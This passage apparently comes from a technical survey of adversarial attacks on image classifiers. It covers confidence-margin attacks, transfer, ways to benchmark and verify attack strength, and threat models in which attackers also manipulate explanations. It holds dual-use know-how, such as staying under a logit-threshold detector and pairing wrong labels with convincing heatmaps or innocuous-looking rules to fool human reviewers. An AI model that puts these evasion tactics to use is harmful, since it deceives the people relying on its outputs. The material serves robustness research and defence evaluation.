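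Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the target's logit rose roughly linearly along the path to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. A network built from piecewise-linear parts divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the sign attack used on the panda than in a random direction. It concludes that these findings falsify the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

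That conclusion seems too strong, since the model's output can rise almost linearly along a path that crosses many regions. But the finding means that the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to how large a perturbation a very confident error needs. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations matched the gradient direction less and less as they grew, and some pointed partly against it.

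### Asking for a margin

The attack by Carlini and Wagner lets the attacker request a confident error directly, through a parameter called kappa. It puts $-\kappa$ in place of the zero in their L2 objective:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\!\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\right)$$

The size term is unchanged. The second term contains the strongest rival's logit minus the target's. This difference falls as the target's margin grows, but the outer maximum keeps the term from falling below $-\kappa$. Once the margin reaches $\kappa$, only a smaller perturbation improves the objective.

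Setting kappa to 2.2 moves the toy classifier's solution from 0.40 to 0.84 and raises the smallest workable $c$ from 0.16 to about 0.34. The attack still minimises size, but only among perturbations that give the target class the required lead.

Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, found that a standard implementation of the search doesn't always reach the chosen kappa. They added a stopping rule that accepts a picture only when the wrong class leads by the required margin and otherwise records a failure. The same rule works with other iterative attacks. Kappa values also aren't comparable across networks, because they are measured in logits, and a lead of 20 means much less if distillation has inflated the network's logits.

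### Spending a fixed budget

The other way to get a confident error is a fixed-budget attack. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, without searching for the decision boundary. In the toy case, a budget of 0.5 lowers both features by 0.5 and gives the wrong label 82% confidence, although 0.286 would have been enough to reach the boundary. With a budget of 0.2, the attack fails.

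GoogLeNet correctly labelled the original photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence, but mislabelled the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs, shown by itself as a picture, a nematode with 8.2% confidence.

The field's best-known adversarial example, a panda misclassified as a gibbon, therefore does not use a minimal perturbation. A confidence of 99.3% puts gibbon at least about 5 logits ahead of every other class. The network's prediction changed somewhere between 57.7% panda and 99.3% gibbon, so a smaller perturbation would have been enough to cause an error. The $\epsilon$ of 0.007 is already about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. An attacker who needs a valid file can't reduce the largest change any further, but could probably leave many pixels unchanged, which would make the perturbation smaller under L0, L1 and L2.

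This attack typically produced confident errors. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^k), y)\right)\right)$$

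Each step moves every value by $\alpha$, and the attack then recomputes the gradient so that it can follow a curved loss. The projection $\Pi$ returns the picture to the nearest point within the budget. Under L-infinity, it resets any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original to exactly $\epsilon$ away.

In the toy case, suppose PGD has a budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2. After two steps, both features have moved by 0.4 and the label is already wrong. The third step increases each shift to 0.6, and the projection reduces it to 0.5, where further steps change nothing. PGD went past the boundary because the loss was still rising there. Its objective doesn't favour smaller perturbations within the budget, so we can learn little about the minimum from the perturbations it finds.

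A network can have a large loss without making a confident error. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct class. If a network spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, the correct class gets 1% and the loss is 4.6. The loss is the same if the network gives 99% to one wrong class and 1% to the correct class. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a stricter goal. They define the "most adversarial example" within a perturbation budget as the one in which the strongest wrong class leads the correct class by the most.

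Within a given perturbation budget, there are usually many errors of about the same severity. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. Yet the perturbations from different starts were nearly at right angles to one another. On networks trained on adversarial examples, the final losses were much lower, so the same budget produced less severe errors. Such training still leaves confident errors, however. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce one MNIST network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%.

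### Why attackers pay for a larger lead

A perturbation that ends exactly on the boundary is fragile. Adding a little random noise to the toy classifier's minimal example restores the correct label about half the time. The 90% example is 0.44 beyond the boundary, so the same noise would almost never undo it. Software makes similar changes to real pictures when it rounds their pixel values or compresses them. OpenAI describes an adversarial picture that was printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a smartphone, and still made a classifier label a washer as a safe. This shows that some perturbations survive such changes, but not that they survive because the wrong label has a larger lead.

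The evidence is better for transfer, when an adversarial example built on one model also fools another. An attacker without access to the target model depends on transfer. Suppose a second toy classifier has a margin of $4a + 3b - 5$, which is also 2 at the original input. The smallest L2 perturbation for the first classifier leaves this margin at 0.08, so the second classifier is still correct. The 90% perturbation lowers it to about −2, and the second classifier makes the same error with 88% confidence.

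Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST. They trained two networks on separate halves of the training data, built adversarial examples on one network with kappa between 0 and 40, and tried them on the other. The success rate rose linearly with kappa up to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at a kappa of 40. They therefore recommend testing any defence for transfer, by building high-confidence examples on an unprotected model and checking that they fail on the protected one. The test needs no gradients from the protected model, so it works even when a defence has made those gradients useless, as distillation did for earlier attacks.

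Li and colleagues measured both how often perturbations transfer between networks and how much distortion this requires. They studied forensic detectors, networks that classify pictures as edited or original, and perturbed edited pictures so that the detectors would classify them as original. Minimal perturbations transfer poorly in this setting. The table shows results for the Carlini and Wagner attack on 500 pictures smoothed with a median filter. Li and colleagues computed the perturbations on one detector and tested them on another with a different architecture. They give distortion as PSNR, a logarithmic measure that falls as the change grows. The last column converts it to the root-mean-square change per pixel.

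| Required margin | Success on the other detector | PSNR (dB) | Change in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 | 0.47 |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 51.5 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 | 1.00 |

Raising success from 8% to 91% took a perturbation about 11 times larger. Increasing the margin from 12 to 13 logits added more distortion than increasing it from 0 to 12, whereas in a linear model each logit would add the same amount. Some of this unevenness may come from the search rather than the network, since the attack finds only upper bounds on the minimum distortion. With a different detector as the source, the margins ran up to 100 and the distortion added per logit rose much more gradually.

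The size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the improvement. At a PSNR of about 48, the Carlini and Wagner attack with a large margin transferred 91% of the time, compared with 71% for a repeated version of FGSM and 52% for a method that randomly resizes and pads the picture to improve transfer. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues also tried continuing an attack until it reached a set distortion, and found that more distortion didn't reliably produce a stronger attack.

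The distortion was acceptable here, since an average change of one brightness level is still very small. It was greater for detectors of resized pictures. At the largest margins, the attacks transferred in 52% to 84% of cases and the PSNR was about 30, which corresponds to a change of roughly 8 levels.

Confidence doesn't guarantee transfer between very different networks. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary search to produce pictures that people can't recognise but networks classify confidently, without having to keep them close to an original picture. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to only 20.7% of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet. That is far above chance for 1,000 classes, but transfer was nearly certain between the two MNIST networks, which shared an architecture and had only ten classes.

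### Too large a lead can expose the attack

An attacker who keeps optimising may end up with logits that no ordinary picture produces. Softmax confidence doesn't reveal this, because in standard 32-bit arithmetic a two-class softmax rounds to exactly 1 once the margin between the logits passes about 17. Margins of 20 and 2,000 therefore both appear as 100% confidence. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) shows three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph that ResNet-50 labelled a radio with a confidence of 1, although their logits were vastly different.

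They call such pictures over-optimised and propose a cheap way to catch them. For each class, the defender collects the winning logits of correctly classified training pictures and sets a threshold:

$$T = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of those logits fall. The rule flags any picture whose winning logit exceeds $T$ as suspicious. With $k = 3$, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine pictures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

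The share of attacks that the threshold catches is much less clear. Ozbulak and colleagues give the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected as 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% for three ImageNet networks. But their formula takes the highest logit that any attack reached for each class and calculates what share of the range from zero to that logit lies above the threshold, which is not the share of examples detected. If the threshold is 20 and one of 500 adversarial examples reaches 100, the formula gives 80%, even if the other 499 stay below 20 and go undetected. The figures do show that attacks can push logits far beyond the normal range, and further on larger images. The highest logits on ImageNet were about 200 times those on MNIST.

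Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the threshold can also stay below it by limiting the logits during the search. They regard an attacker who knows both the model and the defence as an unfair test and offer the rule only as a first filter. But Carlini and colleagues advise assuming such an attacker from the start, and the simplicity of the workaround supports their advice. Kappa already does much of this limiting, since the attack stops rewarding a larger lead once the target has reached the chosen margin. Minimal perturbations don't need a workaround, because they end in a near tie, which doesn't require extreme logits.

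### Confidence and how convincing an error looks

Confidence depends only on the logits, so a confident error wouldn't necessarily convince a person. For 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures that got an average confidence of at least 90% from three different networks. The pictures didn't look like those classes to people.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports the same for networks trained against PGD. The attack started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class. A robust network should become confident only if the noise starts to look like something recognisable, but these networks classified unrecognisable noise with up to 99.99% confidence. For one protected MNIST network, a few of the results came close to a readable 3, 4 or 7, which is some evidence that training against PGD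 ties confidence a little more closely to visible shapes.

Raising the confidence of an error takes a larger perturbation, and a large enough perturbation becomes visible, which can make the error less convincing. This often doesn't matter on undefended networks. For example, the panda perturbation produced an error with 99.3% confidence while remaining invisible. On a network that resists attacks, the decision boundary is further away, so an attacker can add less confidence before a person notices the change.

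The confidence figure may still influence someone who sees it next to the label, and an attacker can falsify it without changing the label. Gao and colleagues used this against membership inference tests, which estimate whether a picture was in a model's training data. These tests rely heavily on the model's confidence in the true label, which tends to be higher for pictures it was trained on. The attack resembled PGD run in reverse, raising that confidence instead of lowering it. On ImageNet pictures, changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 could make a picture from outside the training data pass as part of it. The label was correct before and after the attack, so a test that checks only for wrong labels would have missed it.

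## How close attacks come to the true minimum

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Some defences, such as defensive distillation, weaken attacks by making the gradients useless, which researchers call gradient masking. A failed attack alone doesn't show whether a network is robust or its gradients are masked.

The usual remedy is to run several attacks and count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and they use cross-entropy and DLR as their losses. The third, FAB, searches for a minimum-norm perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings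 in advance so that nobody can weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

On some classifiers, one of the attacks in AutoAttack failed dramatically, but at least one other always worked well. Variety also helps when no attack fails. Two attacks that each succeed on 60% of the pictures may succeed on different ones, so together they can fool the network on more than 60%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many seemingly reliable defences lost a significant part of their measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

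RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. RobustBench tests each defence at one perturbation size, which for CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels out of 255 under L-infinity or a distance of 0.5 under L2.

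### Scoring an attack over all perturbation sizes

The robustness-perturbation curve covers every size at once. If an attack needs a perturbation of size $d(x)$ to fool the network on input $x$, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of inputs with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

An input the network already misclassifies has a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered inputs) and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. A stronger attack finds smaller distances and gives a lower curve, but no attack's curve can lie below the true curve.

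Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, turned this into a score for attacks. They ran a large pool of attacks on the same network and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the resulting curve the attack frontier and the score the Attack Optimality Index:

$$\text{AOI} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{frontier}}}$$

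Here $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero, and each $A$ is the area under a curve from zero to $\varepsilon_{\min}$. An attack scores 1 if it matches the pool's best result on every input, and 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_{\min}$.

Suppose a network classifies three inputs correctly, and one attack in the pool finds these distances:

| Input | Best distance in the pool | This attack's distance |
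|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The frontier reaches zero at 0.6. When clean accuracy is perfect, the area under each curve is the average distance, with any distance above 0.6 counted as 0.6. This area is 0.40 for the frontier and (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.433 for the attack. The index is (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4), or 0.83.

The attack's 0.8 on the third input lowers the index as much as a complete failure would have. The hardest input also sets the scale of the index. If the best distance for the third input were 6 and the attack found it exactly, the index would rise to 0.99, even though the attack's perturbation for the first input would still be 50% too large. An index of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the perturbations are within 1% of the smallest.

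Above all, the index compares an attack with the smallest distances found by a pool of attacks, not with the true minimum. If someone added an attack that found distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the index of the attack in the table would fall from 0.83 to 0.50, though that attack hadn't changed. And if every attack in the pool misses the same nearby adversarial example, the index won't reflect the miss.

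### The same attack in different code

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, drawn from six public libraries and the original authors' code. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some of them defended. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 queries per picture, counting each forward pass for the logits and each backward pass for the gradient as one query. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

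These attacks had the highest average index under each norm:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Index | Best on ImageNet | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | sigma-zero | 98.4% | sigma-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| L-infinity | targeted APGD | 97.6% | targeted APGD | 99.2% |

Sigma-zero, under L0, was the only clear winner. The runner-up, FMN, scored 85.3% on CIFAR-10, while under the other norms the runner-up was within about 2 points of the winner. PDPGD is also a minimum-norm attack, but APGD uses a fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at different budgets to find the smallest one at which it worked. Used this way, it did about as well as attacks designed to minimise the norm.

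Nearly all the leading attacks set the length of each step independently of the length of the gradient, as DDN does, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so even the best attack sometimes returned a larger perturbation than another attack in the pool.

The choice of implementation affected scores more than the choice among good attacks. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, which used up the 2,000-query limit before the attack had tried small budgets. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, so the low score partly reflects the limit. The limit also disadvantages the Carlini and Wagner attack, whose usual search over the penalty constant takes far more than 2,000 queries.

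Under L2 on ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR. The two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10, so a check on small images wouldn't have exposed the problem.

Some of the code didn't work. The original version of BB, the attack that came closest to sigma-zero in an earlier comparison, crashed if the model still classified any picture correctly after the first step. A version of BB in the Foolbox library found an adversarial example for only 38% of CIFAR-10 pictures under L2, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A working attack should succeed on nearly all of them, because an unlimited perturbation can turn a picture into any other. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN and the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool could also crash.

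Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against using library attacks without checking them, particularly in safety-critical or regulated settings. They point to the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A company that tests its system with a faulty attack could wrongly conclude that it meets such a requirement.

### Whole curves and single sizes

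In work published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the index to build combinations of attacks that compete with AutoAttack. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, sigma-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its size limit as it runs. A simple algorithm repeatedly assigned queries to whichever attack would raise the average index most per extra query. It chose the combinations using 17 defended networks, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. They then tested the combinations on 13 other defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

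The table shows the number of defences, out of 13, on which the new combination did at least as well as AutoAttack. Each cell gives the counts at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

| Norm | Index over the whole curve | Accuracy at AutoAttack's usual size |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8, 12, 13 | 2, 7, 10 |
| L2 | 12, 12, 12 | 13, 13, 13 |
| L-infinity | 9, 10, 10 | 4, 5, 5 |

Under L2, AutoAttack overstated robustness. It left one ImageNet defence with 20.3% accuracy, and the 12,000-query combination reduced this to 15.5%. The average difference over the 13 defences was 1.5 points. Under L-infinity, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was still stronger on most defences at its usual size, but only by 0.2 points on average.

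Differences in query use complicate the comparison. AutoAttack needs fewer queries on weak defences because it stops working on a picture once it has fooled the network. Under L1 it never averaged more than 3,682 queries per picture on the 13 defences. Even the smallest combination used more than that, and it still matched AutoAttack at the usual size on only two defences. The combinations have the advantage when measuring a whole curve, because AutoAttack tests one size at a time. Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten sizes and join the points with straight lines. Under L-infinity the two methods often differ by only a tenth or two of a point on the index, so the use of straight lines could determine the result of some comparisons.

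The chosen perturbation size also affects which defence looks best. Scionis and colleagues ranked defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten sizes. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places between one size and another. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places. Some of these moves are between near ties, such as three CIFAR-10 defences with accuracies of 70.3%, 70.9% and 71.1% at the usual L2 size. Above the usual L-infinity size, they saw only one pair of defences change order, so most of the movement under that norm probably happens at smaller sizes.

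But some of the reversals are large. At an L2 distance of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks keeps 71.1% accuracy, while another trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together keeps 58.9%. Their accuracy curves cross at larger distances. To rank defences without choosing a distance, Scionis and colleagues use the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a defence's curve by the area for an imaginary defence that is as robust on each picture as the best real defence for that picture. The second network scores slightly higher on this index, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

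The index still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranks first under L-infinity ranks in the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2. The index also summarises the whole curve in one number, so it includes perturbation sizes that may not matter for a given use. A defender concerned only with tiny perturbations would do better to look at the start of the curve.

Both indices also depend on what is in the pools. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their attacks all rely on gradients, so they can't properly test a defence that masks gradients. AutoAttack is partly protected against this failure because it includes Square Attack.

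### Exact minima on small networks

To measure how far the best known distance is from the true minimum, researchers have to calculate that minimum, which formal verification can do for small networks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) explains that a complete verifier covers every possible input within the permitted range, so its answer is exact but can take a lot of computation.

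Most of these methods rely on the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged (the unit is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a solver can find the smallest perturbation for that combination exactly. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which can reach about $10^{21}$ with 70 units, although a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one.

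*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Some faster methods calculate only a lower bound, which can be very loose. *E-Globe* (2026) reports relative gaps of up to 9.69 times between such bounds and the exact value on ten MNIST digits with a budget of 0.1.

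Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used exact verification to check the Carlini and Wagner attack. They started with the size of the perturbation the attack found, for example 0.042, and used the verifier Reluplex to check for any adversarial example within half that distance. Reluplex either produced one or proved that none existed. Each result narrowed the range in which the minimum could lie, and they repeated the check until the range was less than 0.001 wide.

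Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They tried to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine other digits, which made 90 cases per norm. Under L-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of them. On those 38, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, with an average improvement over the attack of 11.6%. The solved cases were probably the easier ones, because the attack's perturbations averaged 0.063 over all 90.

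Many errors were also larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's perturbation. In these cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the best solution and then settled on a worse one. Starting from random points didn't help much, but a small first step towards the known minimum led the attack straight to it. These results directly show the problem of several bulges in the decision boundary, and suggest that adding more random starts may not fix a search that goes wrong.

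The same method showed that a defence, training on PGD examples, raised the average true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165 in the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for the networks with and without this training. Future attacks can't overturn this result, because it doesn't rely on an attack having failed. But in seven of the 35 cases, the training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

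In a much larger comparison, Marro and Lombardi applied six attacks plus random noise to about 2,250 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine networks per dataset with different architectures and kinds of training. They kept the smallest perturbation found for each picture and compared it with the exact L-infinity minimum. These perturbations were on average 4.1% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the difference was less than one brightness level out of 255. Faster attack settings did about as well and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The full experiment, including the exact solutions, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

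The errors were also regular enough that a straight line predicted the true minimum from the pool's distance with an $R^2$ above 0.99. A defender could therefore use the line to correct the estimate, but only for networks similar to those it was fitted on.

These results support using a pool of attacks to estimate distances, but the networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, while ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks in AttackBench, has about 25 million. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of ordinary pictures correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the pictures for which the solver couldn't prove the minimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and attacks might do worse on those. On a full-sized vision transformer, APGD missed many perturbations that a restricted version of the same attack found, so errors on large networks are probably larger than 2% to 4%.

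An attack can also come close to the minimum distance without finding the worst error within a budget. *E-Globe* measured the worst possible margin for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. PGD's results often missed it by more than 0.2, while *E-Globe*'s own optimiser missed it by less than 0.005. But PGD ran for only 0.002 seconds per picture, so this tested a very short search.

### A theorem about random networks

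For large networks, theory offers some information about the size of the true minimum. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result about convolutional networks, the type that applies the same small filters across a whole picture. If the picture $x$ has $d$ values, the network has an adversarial example at an L2 distance of order

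$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and one gradient step of suitable length finds it. They call this distance essentially the smallest possible, because a linear classifier with random weights already requires a perturbation of that order.

The proof uses the earlier rule that distance is margin divided by gradient length. With high probability, the network's output on the original picture is at most some constant $a$, and its gradient there has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the picture, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length is still at least $2C/3$. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the output by at least $4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so the output changes sign and the label changes. Neither constant grows with the picture's dimension $d$, while the picture's norm grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation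 becomes smaller relative to the picture as $d$ increases.

The theorem holds with a probability of at least 95%, under these assumptions:

- the weights are random Gaussian numbers, as in a network before training
- the number of layers is constant, and the layers don't widen too much from one to the next
- the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it
- the network chooses between two classes
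- the pixel values are between −1 and 1, and most are not close to zero

"Most" in the title therefore refers to random draws of the weights, not to the networks that people train and use. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.26%, and DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the picture's norm. The similarity is weak evidence, since the theorem doesn't specify the constant and GoogLeNet is a trained ReLU network with 1,000 classes. The result makes the existence of small perturbations less surprising, but it doesn't show how close an attack on a trained network has come to the smallest one.

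### Distance and label

Every score in this section is calculated from the distance between two pictures and the label of the altered one. The robustness-perturbation curve counts labels at each distance, both indices are ratios of areas based on such curves, and an exact verifier searches for the shortest distance to a different label. None of these calculations uses the explanation. Suppose two attacks change the label from panda to gibbon with perturbations of equal size, but one leaves the heatmap on the animal while the other moves it to the bamboo. AttackBench, AutoAttack and Reluplex would all treat the two results as identical.

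## The argument that threat models should include explanations

A person looking at those two results could tell them apart. If the label is gibbon and the heatmap is on the bamboo, the reader has a reason to doubt the label. If the heatmap is on the animal, the label looks better supported than it is. The argument for adding explanations to threat models generalises from cases like this one, and it has four premises:

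1. In many uses, a person sees the label and an explanation before acting.
2. An attack that aims only at the label may produce an explanation that gives it away, so its success rate can overstate the danger.
3. An attacker may control the explanation too, so a defender who trusts explanations as a safeguard can understate the danger.
4. A wrong explanation of a right label can do harm, and a test that checks only labels counts this as a failed attack.

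If these premises hold, a threat model that defines success by the label alone is incomplete wherever somebody reads the explanation.

### Counting harm instead of wrong labels

Suppose an attack does harm only through what a person does after seeing the output. The share of attacks that end in harm is then

$$H = P(\text{wrong label}) \cdot P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong label}) + P(\text{right label}) \cdot P(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{right label})$$

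A label-only test measures only the first of these four probabilities. The table below gives invented figures for three attacks, each run on 100 pictures that the classifier originally labelled correctly. The joint attack controls both the label and the explanation.

| Attack | Wrong labels | Wrong labels the reader accepts | Right labels followed by harm | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
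| Label only | 95 | 40% | 0 | 38 |
| Joint | 80 | 90% | 0 | 72 |
| Explanation only | 0 | n/a | 30 | 30 |

On a label-only test, the joint attack would score lower than the attack on the label, although it does nearly twice as much harm. The attack on the explanation would score zero.

The reversal depends on the acceptance rates. If readers accepted 60% of the wrong labels from both attacks, the label-only attack would cause 57 harmful outcomes and the joint attack 48, the same ranking as in the label-only test. With these success rates, the joint attack does more harm only if readers accept its errors at least 19% more often. The argument therefore needs evidence that explanations change what people accept, not just that attackers can change explanations.

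Label-only testing also has a good defence. A joint attack has to solve a harder problem than the standard minimum-norm attack:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad g(f, x+\delta) \in E$$

Here $g$ is the explanation, as before, and $E$ is the set of explanations that would suit the attacker. Any perturbation that meets both conditions changes the label, so the joint minimum cannot be smaller than the label-only minimum. A defender who knows the true label-only minimum, and who treats every wrong label as a failure, therefore has a lower bound on the size of any joint attack.

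The estimate stops being safe when the defender assumes that people will catch some of the errors. A hospital might accept a classifier that keeps only 60% accuracy under attack because it expects a doctor to catch the errors by looking at the heatmap. If the attacker can choose the heatmap, that check may not work. The estimate also doesn't cover attacks that change the heatmap but not the label.

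### When the model, the person and the truth disagree

Researchers have developed a framework for attacks on classifiers that explain their outputs to people. It compares three answers to the question of what a picture shows: the model's label, the label a person would give unaided, and the true class. There are five ways for these to agree or disagree:

- all three agree
- only the model is wrong
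- only the person is wrong
- the model and the person give the same wrong answer
- the model and the person give different wrong answers

In the panda example, only the model is wrong. Most research on adversarial examples is about errors like this, but they are the easiest for a person to catch, because anyone can see that the animal is a panda. An attacker who needs a person to accept the error wants the person and the model to give the same wrong answer. The attacker can fool the person's eyes, as Elsayed and colleagues did with pictures shown for a fraction of a second, or choose a picture that the person can't confidently judge alone and pair the wrong label with a convincing explanation.

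The framework then compares the explanation on display with the one a person would give, and considers which class the displayed explanation fits. This produces four main cases, shown here for the panda photograph:

| Case | Label | Displayed explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Right | Differs from a person's explanation | "Panda", with the heatmap on the bamboo |
| A.2.1 | Wrong | Fits the wrong label | "Gibbon", with the heatmap on the dark limbs |
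| A.2.2 | Wrong | Fits some third class | "Gibbon", with the heatmap on the round ears, which suggest a koala |
| A.3 | Wrong | Fits the true class, as a person would explain it | "Gibbon", with the heatmap on the black eye patches |

**In A.1, the label is right but the explanation is wrong.** Suppose a lender's model correctly refuses a loan but the explanation is wrong, so the applicant fixes the wrong thing. In the loan version of the toy classifier, the margin for refusal was 2, and halving the missed payments would have reached the boundary. If a tampered explanation led the applicant to cut debt by 0.3 instead, the margin would fall only to 1.1, and the lender would refuse again. An attacker could also discredit a sound model by making it appear to have used the applicant's race or religion, or hide an unsound model's use of them.

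A subtler version, A.1.1, highlights features that fit the label but aren't the ones that matter most. A reader is unlikely to notice because nothing in the explanation looks false.

In A.2.1, the model gives a wrong label and the explanation supports it, so the reader has a reason to believe the label. The framework treats this as the most direct extension of an ordinary adversarial example.

In case **A.2.2**, the picture, the label and the explanation each point to a different class. An attacker would find it hard to fool an attentive reader this way. An attack that ignores the explanation could still produce this mismatch by accident, which could reveal the attack.

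**A.3** pairs a wrong label with the explanation a person would give for the right one. The familiar explanation may increase the reader's trust in the model, but it also conflicts with the label, so the attack works best when the explanation could fit both classes. Heatmaps often can, because they show where the important pixels are but not how the model used them. A reader who sees bright eye patches beside the label "gibbon" may conclude only that the model used the face.

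Other kinds of explanation call for different tactics. Some classifiers explain a label by showing prototypes, which are typical examples or parts that resemble the input image. The attacker needs the closest prototypes to share visible features with the image and the most distant ones to lack them. This is easier when the prototypes are general concepts or parts, because more images match them. If the explanation is a rule, the attacker wants one that reproduces the decision but mentions only neutral features. For example, a model that predicts reoffending could reach its decision on unethical grounds while the displayed rule looked acceptable.

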